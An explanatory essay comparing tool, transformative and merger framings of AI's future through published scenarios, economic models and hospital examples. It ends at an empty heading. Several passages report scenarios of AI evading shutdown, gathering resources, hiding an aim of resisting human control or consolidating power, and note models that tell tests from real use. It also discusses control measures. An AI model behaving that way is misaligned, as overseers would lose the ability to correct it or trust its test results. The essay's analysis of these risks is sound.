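# AI as a tool, as a transformative force, or as something humans merge with: three framings of the future and what each implies for society

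## What do the three framings say, and what separates them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that requires thought when people do it, such as reading a scan, writing a program or planning a delivery route. Most writing about where AI might lead starts from one of three pictures: AI stays a tool, it becomes a force that acts on society in its own right, or people and machines combine. Writers tend to choose a picture before they begin to argue, and that choice determines much of what they conclude, including which dangers seem urgent and what governments should do now.

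In the tool framing, AI amplifies human intentions, and people keep setting the goals and making the decisions. Its best-known advocates are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

The transformative framing is the view that AI will do nearly all valuable work without people and become a force for change in its own right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is a prominent advocate of this view.

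In the merger framing, humans and machines will combine, through implants, uploading (copying a mind into a computer) or both, into something no longer simply human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for this view the longest. He expects the merger by 2045, according to *Three AI Futures*, a skeptical opinion piece in Communications of the ACM.

The camps disagree about whether people will still be in control and doing the work, not about the size of AI's effects, so the word "transformative" can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, they and the *AI 2027* team agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet did.

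### What AI does in late 2026, and some terms

In 2023 most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time. By late 2026 companies also deploy agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, often with little human oversight. They create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new models have raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. On some tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, AI outscores experts with doctorates. Leading developers now use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests harder to trust.

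Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but authors set different thresholds. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) require this only for "a wide range" of cognitive tasks, and they cite work that finds existing models already qualify. The *Common Ground* essay defines "strong AGI" much more strictly, as systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. So two people can agree on everything the machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will necessarily be able to tell whether AGI has been reached, even afterwards.

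Transformative AI has two common definitions. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 by its effects, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Growiec and colleagues define it by ability, as AI that enables unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans. They add that such AI would automate all human labour "if implemented". That condition is important because machines could have the ability for years before hospitals, courts and firms let them use it.

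Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. Neither camp in the *Common Ground* essay thinks anyone has solved alignment. Alignment is also separate from the choice of framing, because an AI that does all the work might be well or badly aligned. Growiec and colleagues assume in their economic analysis that it is aligned.

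### Three questions that separate the framings

| | Tool | Transformative | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals and takes the decisions? | People | Increasingly, AI systems | People whose judgement is partly machine |
| Does production still need human thinking? | Yes | No | Yes, but no longer unaided |
| Does the line between person and machine hold? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who tells an AI agent to cut a hospital's waiting list sets the goal, but the agent may then make a thousand decisions that no person sees. Under the tool framing, people must therefore be able to follow what the system is doing and overrule it, as well as give the first instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, since they expect a good part of the work left for humans to be controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

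Whether production still needs human thinking has an exact form in economics. Growiec and colleagues treat output as the product of two things that need each other: physical capital (machines, computers, robots) and the thinking that directs it. That thinking, S, combines human work H and AI's work A. One formula they offer for it is

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω]^(1/ω)

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily one kind of thinking replaces the other. If ω is below zero the two are complements, and this is the tool case. If ω is above zero, up to a maximum of 1, they are substitutes, and this is the transformative case.

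Some made-up numbers show how much the sign of ω affects S. If β is one half and there is one unit of each kind of thinking, S is 1. Multiplying the AI by a hundred raises S to about 1.98 when ω is −1, and to 50.5 when ω is 1. When ω is −1, adding more AI can never raise S above 2, because there is still only one unit of human thought, and removing that unit reduces S to zero. When ω is 1, removing it only lowers S from 50.5 to 50.

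Growiec and colleagues also allow for an intermediate stage, in which AI does some essential tasks alone and others still need a person. The tasks AI can't yet do therefore matter more than the average task. If machines can handle ninety-five of a hospital's hundred essential steps, it still needs people for the other five. The researchers use the model to organise the possibilities and make no quantitative predictions with it. The model can't be used to predict the sign of ω in 2035, which is roughly what the tool and transformative camps disagree about.

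The formula also assumes that H and A are separate quantities. A device that does part of a person's thinking inside that person's head counts as neither H nor A, so merger is not a midpoint between the other two framings.

The line between using AI and merging with it is less clear than it looks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, and not because of our biology. On that view, people have been extending their minds without surgery since they learned to write. A workable test is whether a person can put the machine down and still say which part of a judgement came from it. A doctor with a tablet can usually do this. If an implant were so closely integrated that a doctor could not, the doctor would no longer just be using a tool.

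### The same hospital three times

A patient comes in with a cough, and a chest scan shows a faint shadow.

In the tool hospital, software marks the shadow and estimates the odds of cancer. A radiologist looks at the image, agrees or disagrees, and decides whether to order a biopsy. The hospital pays her a salary and the software company a fee. If she misses a tumour, she and the hospital are responsible, and the company may be too if its program misled her. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who covers whose losses.

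Much of this hospital exists at the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, according to Prospect magazine, yet employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of their profession. This fits a negative ω fairly well, but the figure dates from 2025 and covers only one specialty in one hospital system.

In the AI-run hospital, a system orders the scan, reads it, books the biopsy and picks the treatment without a doctor's approval. A human board may set the overall aim or leave that to the system too. Most of the income goes to whoever owns the models, the computers and the robots. Growiec and colleagues think it possible that physical work will take longer to automate than cognitive work, in which case nurses would keep their wages longer than radiologists. If a treatment turns out to be wrong, no person chose it, so a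 court would have to consider whether the owner, the developer or the authority that approved the system is liable.

Utah has taken a small step in this direction. Since January 2026, the state has let an agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions by itself for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Les agents IA arrivent en médecine. Que faut-il en attendre ?* (2026), an article on the French-language medical site iamedicale.org. Doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class. Renewing prescriptions is a much narrower task than running a ward, and the state chose the drugs and the checks, so people still set the goals. But the article points out that the doctor's job changes, because a careful reader can catch a chatbot's false text, while an agent that errs may already have sent the message or filled in the form. The doctor therefore has to supervise the agent instead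 of reading its output.

Few researchers have tested agents on real wards, so it is unclear whether the agents are ready for more. In *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) finds that the evidence is mostly technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work. Ardic also treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than something built into the agents, which would mean that doctors stay involved only as long as someone requires it.

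In the merger framing, the hospital's radiologist has an implant. She looks at the shadow on a scan and knows that it is malignant. Her confidence feels like long experience, but it comes partly from ten million scans she has never seen. In a sense, she makes the decision. She draws the salary, though the firm that maintains the implant may want a share of it, and she may not be able to keep the job without the device. If she is wrong, she can't tell whether the error was her own. A log of the implant's signals would help a court only if the machine's contribution could be separated from hers, and in a full merger it could not be.

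Nothing like a merger of humans and AI exists. The implants now in trials are for patients, and they mostly carry signals out of the brain. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, can move a cursor by thought. Musk thinks the technology leads to humans and machines becoming one. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In November 2026, Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported the company's announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support a later request to sell a device. The implant remains investigational.

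### Scenarios and forecasts

The three hospitals are scenarios, which are detailed accounts of ways the future could go that planners use to test their plans. A forecast, by contrast, gives the likelihood of something or when its author expects it. A hospital director can check whether her insurance would cover the AI-run version without believing that it will ever open.

Readers often confuse a scenario with a forecast, especially when its title contains a date. *AI 2027* tells a story in which strong AGI arrives in 2027, which its authors consider plausible but faster than they expect. In the *Common Ground* essay, three of them give their median dates, the year by which each thinks strong AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, as 2030, 2033 and 2035. When they published the scenario, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. If strong AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that would not refute their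 forecasts, although it would count somewhat against them. But an author can also abuse the distinction by using a vivid date to get attention and later saying "it was only a scenario". Publishing the medians next to the story, as this team did, guards against this.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios with specific dates. They consider the exercise meaningful only to people who already hold the other worldview, and they think that human choices leave very different futures open. Their reason is reasonable, but their view gives planners less to test plans against.

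### Description, prediction and recommendation

"AI is a tool" can be a description of today's systems, a prediction about later ones, or a recommendation about how to build and use them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean all three by "normal technology". It is reasonable to hold all three, but each needs its own evidence, and many bad arguments use the evidence for one to support another.

Probably the most common mistake is to treat a description of the present as a prediction. Someone observes that doctors still make the decisions at the Mayo Clinic and concludes that they always will. But *AI 2027* also expects AI to work mostly as a tool until strong AGI arrives, so the observation is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor have complained about a version of this mistake that favoured their own view. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in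 2025. They replied that their argument had never depended on capabilities ceasing to improve, only on society absorbing them slowly, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either.

People also mistake recommendations for predictions. In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, the AMA distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA can hold this position on what should happen even while Utah does something else.

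People also make the opposite mistake of taking a prediction as an endorsement. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI may soon be able to run most things, but it also signed a statement with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

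## How do published scenarios sort the possible futures of AI?

Writers distinguished the three framings long before today's AI systems existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described three ways for people and machines to work together. A machine could extend a person, as a crane extends an arm, while the person did all the directing. A machine could take over the work entirely, with a few people left to tend it. In the third arrangement, which he called symbiosis, a person and a computer would think together so closely that they did better than either could alone. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work.

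Licklider had timed his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for instance by finding data and plotting graphs. One man's record is weak evidence, but it shows which work he wanted to hand over to machines. In the symbiosis he proposed, people still set the goals and need no surgery, so it is a tool future. But he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its work eventually, and that symbiosis might last ten years or five hundred before they did. He therefore saw the tool and transformative futures as successive stages, while many later writers present them as alternatives.

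Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, worked out the tool framing more fully in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person's language, equipment, methods and training as a single system in which improving any part would help the person solve harder problems. He tied a pencil to a brick and showed how much it slowed people's writing. He took this as a sign that clumsy tools can hold back thought, and reasoned that better ones can advance it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human intelligence lies in the mastery of tools descends from this idea.

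In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He listed four ways this intelligence might arise: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so, links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge contrasted AI with "intelligence amplification", which he thought was the easier route. Engelbart saw amplification as a way to keep people in charge of their problems, whereas Vinge thought it would lead to the same break in history as AI.

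### Typologies since 2017

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a well-known scheme for sorting possible futures, the twelve outcomes that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his book *Life 3.0*. They differ mainly in whether superintelligence arrives and who holds power if it does. In three, it never arrives because a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself first. In five, AI rules people or replaces them, with results that range from a benevolent dictatorship to extinction.

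Tegmark's scenario for AI as a tool is "Enslaved God", in which people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth, for good or ill. AI therefore doesn't have to be weak to remain a tool, though whether people could keep control of a superintelligence is a separate question.

Cyborgs appear in three of the twelve outcomes and uploaded minds in two, but only part of the population ever merges. In "Libertarian Utopia", for example, ordinary humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live side by side under a system of property rights. Merger can therefore happen within several otherwise different futures.

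In *Three AI Futures* (2025), an essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Peter Denning treats the merger of humans and AI as one of three possible futures. The other two are "the Utopia", in which automation provides almost everything at almost no cost, and "Agentic AI", in which many autonomous agents provide services. He thinks the Merger and the Utopia are unlikely, and worries much more about where agents may lead.

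The closest Denning comes to a plain tool category is the bottom rung of a ladder of automation that he takes from a book by S. M. Sohn, where AI assistants help people in their jobs. On the higher rungs, agents run business processes, then AI runs whole companies, and finally AI runs the government. Businesses say they want agents to take over drudgery so that people can do better work, which would be a future with AI as a tool. Denning fears that their practices lead away from that future, because they tend to measure productivity by how fast a task gets done rather than by how much more a person can do.

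Denning's argument also doesn't depend on AGI. Even a simple customer service robot takes a decision out of human hands if it allows no exceptions. This is a reasonable objection to typologies that tie loss of human control to superintelligence. But his evidence is mostly familiar annoyances, such as call centres that nobody can reach, and these fall far short of a government that nobody can correct.

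In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) looks at AI in three ways at once instead of sorting its possible futures. Through the lens of risk, AI resembles nuclear technology, because some of its failures could be catastrophic and irreversible. Through the lens of transformation, it resembles the Industrial Revolution, and through that of continuity, it is the next step after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones.

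Most of what Makrehchi calls "transformation" is a tool future with large economic effects, because he expects AI to automate tasks within jobs while people move towards judgement and oversight. The break that the transformative camp expects appears in his paper mainly as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. None of the three lenses covers humans merging with AI.

He also proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies:

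- Do simple trends still predict how well new models perform?
- Do AI systems improve their own training or deployment without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new harm appears?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- Do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or do changes overwhelm them within months?

These questions are more useful than the lenses because people can check the answers, which needn't agree. For example, AI could improve its own training while schools and courts still had years to adapt. Makrehchi therefore prefers to ask how far along each path the world is. He also points out that past upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, eventually came under some kind of governance. This is somewhat reassuring, although no earlier technology could do research on its own successor.

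### How the UK government built its scenarios

Government studies usually build scenarios by listing uncertainties and combining their possible outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes this method in unusual detail. To create its original set of scenarios in 2023, the Office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that were hard to predict and would greatly affect the future of AI. It gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. The team then tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

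For the new set, published in June 2026, the Office separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs are different matters. That gave it six uncertainties:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries build the best systems, and who can use them.
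- **Security:** whether AI stays controllable, and how much damage malicious users do.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly complements workers or substitutes for them.
- **Global cooperation:** how far countries agree on rules, and how far they compete.

The Office grouped its scenarios into three trajectories of AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at almost all of them. The Office then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

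| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a market correction holds back growth, and law, public opposition and unreliable systems limit what people let AI do. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to the best private ones. Small firms and criminals both benefit. Companies in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. So the Office, like Denning, doesn't limit loss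 of control to the most capable machines.

Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy bears most directly on the three framings because both have a capability score of 3. In both, AI can automate most tasks a remote worker could do, including some that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A hospital that uses AI as a tool could therefore have the same software as one run by AI.

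The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios differ in how people use AI. In Augmented Growth, social, legal and practical constraints, including a shortage of computing power, keep humans "in the loop" for most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more without drastically cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms hand whole projects to agents, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Two American companies supply the leading systems, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

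On this account, capability alone doesn't determine whether AI remains a tool or becomes a transformative force. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on institutions. But the Office also warns that the constraints in Augmented Growth may stop applying to more and more occupations as society adapts. Augmented Growth would then be a stage on the way to something like Transformation Economy, much as Licklider expected symbiosis to be a passing stage.

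Take-Off adds AI with goals of its own. The leading system accidentally acquired a hidden aim of resisting human control during training. Its operators have given it power over critical systems because they fear losing an arms race with China. People still sign off on the big decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. In Transformation Economy, by contrast, AI systems generally do what their operators intend.

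The Office acknowledges several of the set's weaknesses. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it accepts that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low. None of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A department that tests its plans against all five will therefore not have tested them against the best-known version of the tool framing.

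Augmented Growth is also new, with no equivalent in the 2023 set. The Office added it partly to balance risks with opportunities, and does not estimate how likely any of the five scenarios is.

The Office left UK government policy out of all five scenarios so that departments could use them to test policies. This is hard to do consistently, since Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn has a 3 for distribution and access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

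The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set, using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it.

### Sorting by capability alone

Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, vary much less in their scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed existing research, interviewed nine experts and extended current trends. They also scored AI in each path on nine abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. AI scored 2 or 3 on all nine in late 2024. In the accelerating path, it reaches 5 on seven by 2030 and 4 on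 the two that involve robots and physical work.

The paths differ partly in how quickly AI masters longer tasks, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. In the continuing path, the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts keeps doubling at its current rate. In the slowing path, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and in the accelerating path, each comes 10 per cent faster.

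These small differences compound. If the first doubling takes seven months, roughly the historical pace for software tasks, a steady pace multiplies task length by about 380 over five years. The slowing rule multiplies it by about 29, and the accelerating rule by about 360,000 if each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. The accelerating rule would fit infinitely many doublings into 70 months, so it can't be taken literally for long.

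In the stalled path that Hobbs and colleagues describe, using information up to October 2025, AI can complete four-hour software tasks in mid-2030. The Government Office for Science reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already measured about twelve hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared, so the path was soon out of date on this measure. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in that path.

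Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants of their paths. "AI as a Narrow Tool" is a variant of the stalled path, in which AI gets better at limited tasks such as coding and mathematics but can't combine them to pursue a larger aim. AGI and superintelligence are variants of the accelerating path. People direct AI less closely from one path to the next. They write detailed prompts in the stalled path and set only the overall direction and limits in the continuing one. In the accelerating path, AI can revise its own strategic goals.

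The experts the team interviewed didn't think AI would have to stop improving to remain a tool, although readers could easily conclude that from this arrangement. They pointed out that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice, as the UK's two middle scenarios also suggest. Their expectations for 2030 fitted the slowing and continuing paths, but they all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

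### Speed and concentration

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), arranges five scenarios along two axes. The first is whether progress is gradual, or fast because AI automates AI research. The second is whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. CFG warns that their placement on the axes is approximate.

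The axes simplify a more elaborate method. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, removed the combinations that contained them, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, then criticised the drafts.

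CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Choosing scenarios for their relevance to policy makes sense in a planning exercise, but it means that the number of bad endings among the ten doesn't show how likely disaster is.

CFG dropped job loss from its nine core factors, reasoning that it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. Anyone who agrees will tend to predict the future of work from the progress of AI. The UK's Government Office for Science instead made job loss a separate uncertainty, so two of its scenarios can have equally capable AI and very different labour markets. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, the study behind the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), is closer to the UK's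 approach because it combines the advance of AI with how ready the workforce is.

The clearest example of AI as a tool in CFG's scenarios is "A bright winter", one ending of Plateau. An enormous training run disappoints investors in 2027, funding collapses, and society gets time to adapt. By 2029 people increasingly see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit". In the Big AI scenario, agents transform productivity but still need human oversight, while a few companies gain great power. People can keep directing AI in their daily work while losing influence over the firms that supply it. In "Loss of Control", one ending of the faster scenarios, AI systems try to consolidate power.

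### Where tool, transformative and merger futures fall

The table places the futures from each set of scenarios under the three framings. Several placements are judgement calls, because most of these writers sorted their scenarios by other criteria.

| Set | What it varies | Tool | Transformative | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider (1960) | How people and machines share the work | Extended humans, symbiosis | Full automation | None |
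| Engelbart (1962) | How well tools and methods support thought | The whole scheme | None | None |
| Vinge (1993) | The route to superhuman intelligence | None | Computers or networks | Close links between people and computers |
| Tegmark (2017) | Whether superintelligence arrives, and who holds power | Enslaved God | Five outcomes in which AI rules or replaces people | Cyborgs in three outcomes, uploads in two |
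| Denning (2025) | Where AI development leads | Only as the lowest level of automation | Utopia, Agentic AI | The Merger |
| Makrehchi | The historical comparison | Continuity, most of transformation | Part of risk | None |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | Slow Burn, Augmented Growth, most of Open Frontier | Transformation Economy, Take-Off | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability | Stalling and slowing progress | Accelerating progress | None |
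| CFG | Speed and concentration, built from nine factors | Plateau, much of Big AI | Take-off | None among its listed factors |

Neither the UK nor the OECD set includes a future in which humans merge with AI, and neither gives a reason. The Government Office for Science mentions neuroscience only as a field that might help engineers design better AI. Hobbs and colleagues mention prosthetics as an example of progress in specialised systems, and say their scenarios aren't exhaustive. None of the factors CFG lists concerns implants or uploading, although one is whether the public believes AI is conscious.

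Merger is most likely missing because these studies look mainly to 2030 and brain implants are still in trials. But the UK scenarios also look ahead to 2040 without mentioning merger, so the method probably matters too. All three studies start with what could change about AI, its makers and its users' behaviour. They treat the human body and brain as fixed, so they are unlikely to produce a merger scenario however many combinations they test.

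One scenario in the UK set, Augmented Growth, does come close to merging. AI weakens many workers' own cognitive skills, and many depend on it so completely that they struggle to do their jobs when it fails. Like the radiologist with a device in her head, they can no longer stop using AI, though they have no implants.

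## Could advanced AI remain a tool?

Someone who answers yes may be predicting that AI will remain a tool because of how technologies spread and how organisations use them, or proposing that people keep it one by refusing to build certain kinds of system. A person can accept one and reject the other. The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks AI companies are on course to build something that nobody could call a tool, but that governments can still stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, mainly because of how markets, laws and institutions already work.

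### From a new method to a changed society

The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* rests on four stages. Researchers invent methods that give AI new capabilities, companies build products from them, people and firms start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as the example. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and eventually software becomes extremely personalised.

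Methods can improve suddenly, although Narayanan and Kapoor say some things slow progress even at this stage, such as the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. For example, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to gain recognition in fields that publish more papers.

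AI products take longer to develop because they have to be reliable as well as capable. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let engineers collect more data, which they used to improve the driving further. But this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough before engineers could attempt a larger one. Tests can also make a product look more reliable than it is. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

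Early adoption depends on how much people use a product, not just on whether they have access to it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, so they are better evidence that access and use differ than that adoption is still slow.

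Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and saw large gains only after they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. Some institutions barely adapt at all, such as air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost.

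The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. But even if the chain is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, that only gives society more time. Factories took forty years to reorganise around electricity, but the change was complete. If firms took as long to hand their decisions to AI, AI would still end up making them. To show that AI will remain a tool, Narayanan and Kapoor need further arguments about power and control.

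### Capability, power and human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about "superintelligence" confuse capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they argue that a highly capable system leads to loss of control only if it also acquires power. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI that makes important decisions. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will inevitably get power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from getting power. For example, a diagnostic program that can't order drugs can do harm only if people trust its advice too readily.

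They also reject the familiar picture in which AI surpasses humans on a scale of intelligence that runs from mice to Einstein and beyond. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, yet modern people can alter the planet's climate with their tools, which now include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

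Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, objects that nothing about evolving on the African savannah would have brought people close to the limit of a skill such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant the limit of the unaided brain. They argue that better polls, training and software have already raised what human forecasters can do, and that AI will raise it again.

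This answers Alexander's point about biology, but comparing a person using AI with the AI alone is too weak a test, because the person can always do at least as well by agreeing with the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this happens in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think few important tasks are like chess, since few depend on rapid calculation. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people control the whole. If more tasks turn out to be like chess than they expect, people using AI will still match AI alone on those tasks, but they will no longer contribute to the result.

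### Control without alignment

Whether people stay in charge therefore depends on how they supervise systems they can't outperform. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extremes: aligning the AI and letting it make the safety decisions, or having a person approve every action. They doubt that either can contribute much. Alignment often fails against misuse because the AI lacks context. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Requiring approval for every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

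Between these extremes, they list methods that engineers already use for other machines and software. Suppose a hospital lets an agent book biopsies. Under a rule that security engineers call least privilege, the agent can open the appointment system but not the payroll or pharmacy systems. Any booking can be cancelled within a day of being made. If the daily number of bookings doubles, a circuit breaker stops them all until someone investigates. A simpler program checks each booking and sends unusual ones to a doctor. These measures don't require the agent to share the hospital's aims.

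Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will adopt such measures because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety without suffering for it, because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm. So the market works as a check where people can see a failure and tell which company caused it.

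Another safeguard is for organisations to trust AI with minor tasks before major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible runs red lights and steals, its owners will scrap it long before they let it manage a factory. This works only if a system's behaviour in minor tasks is a good guide to how it will behave in major ones. Some models can already tell a test from real use, and such a model could pass every minor trial and still misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. The AI Futures Project doesn't accept that control without alignment is enough.

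### How the argument has changed since 2025

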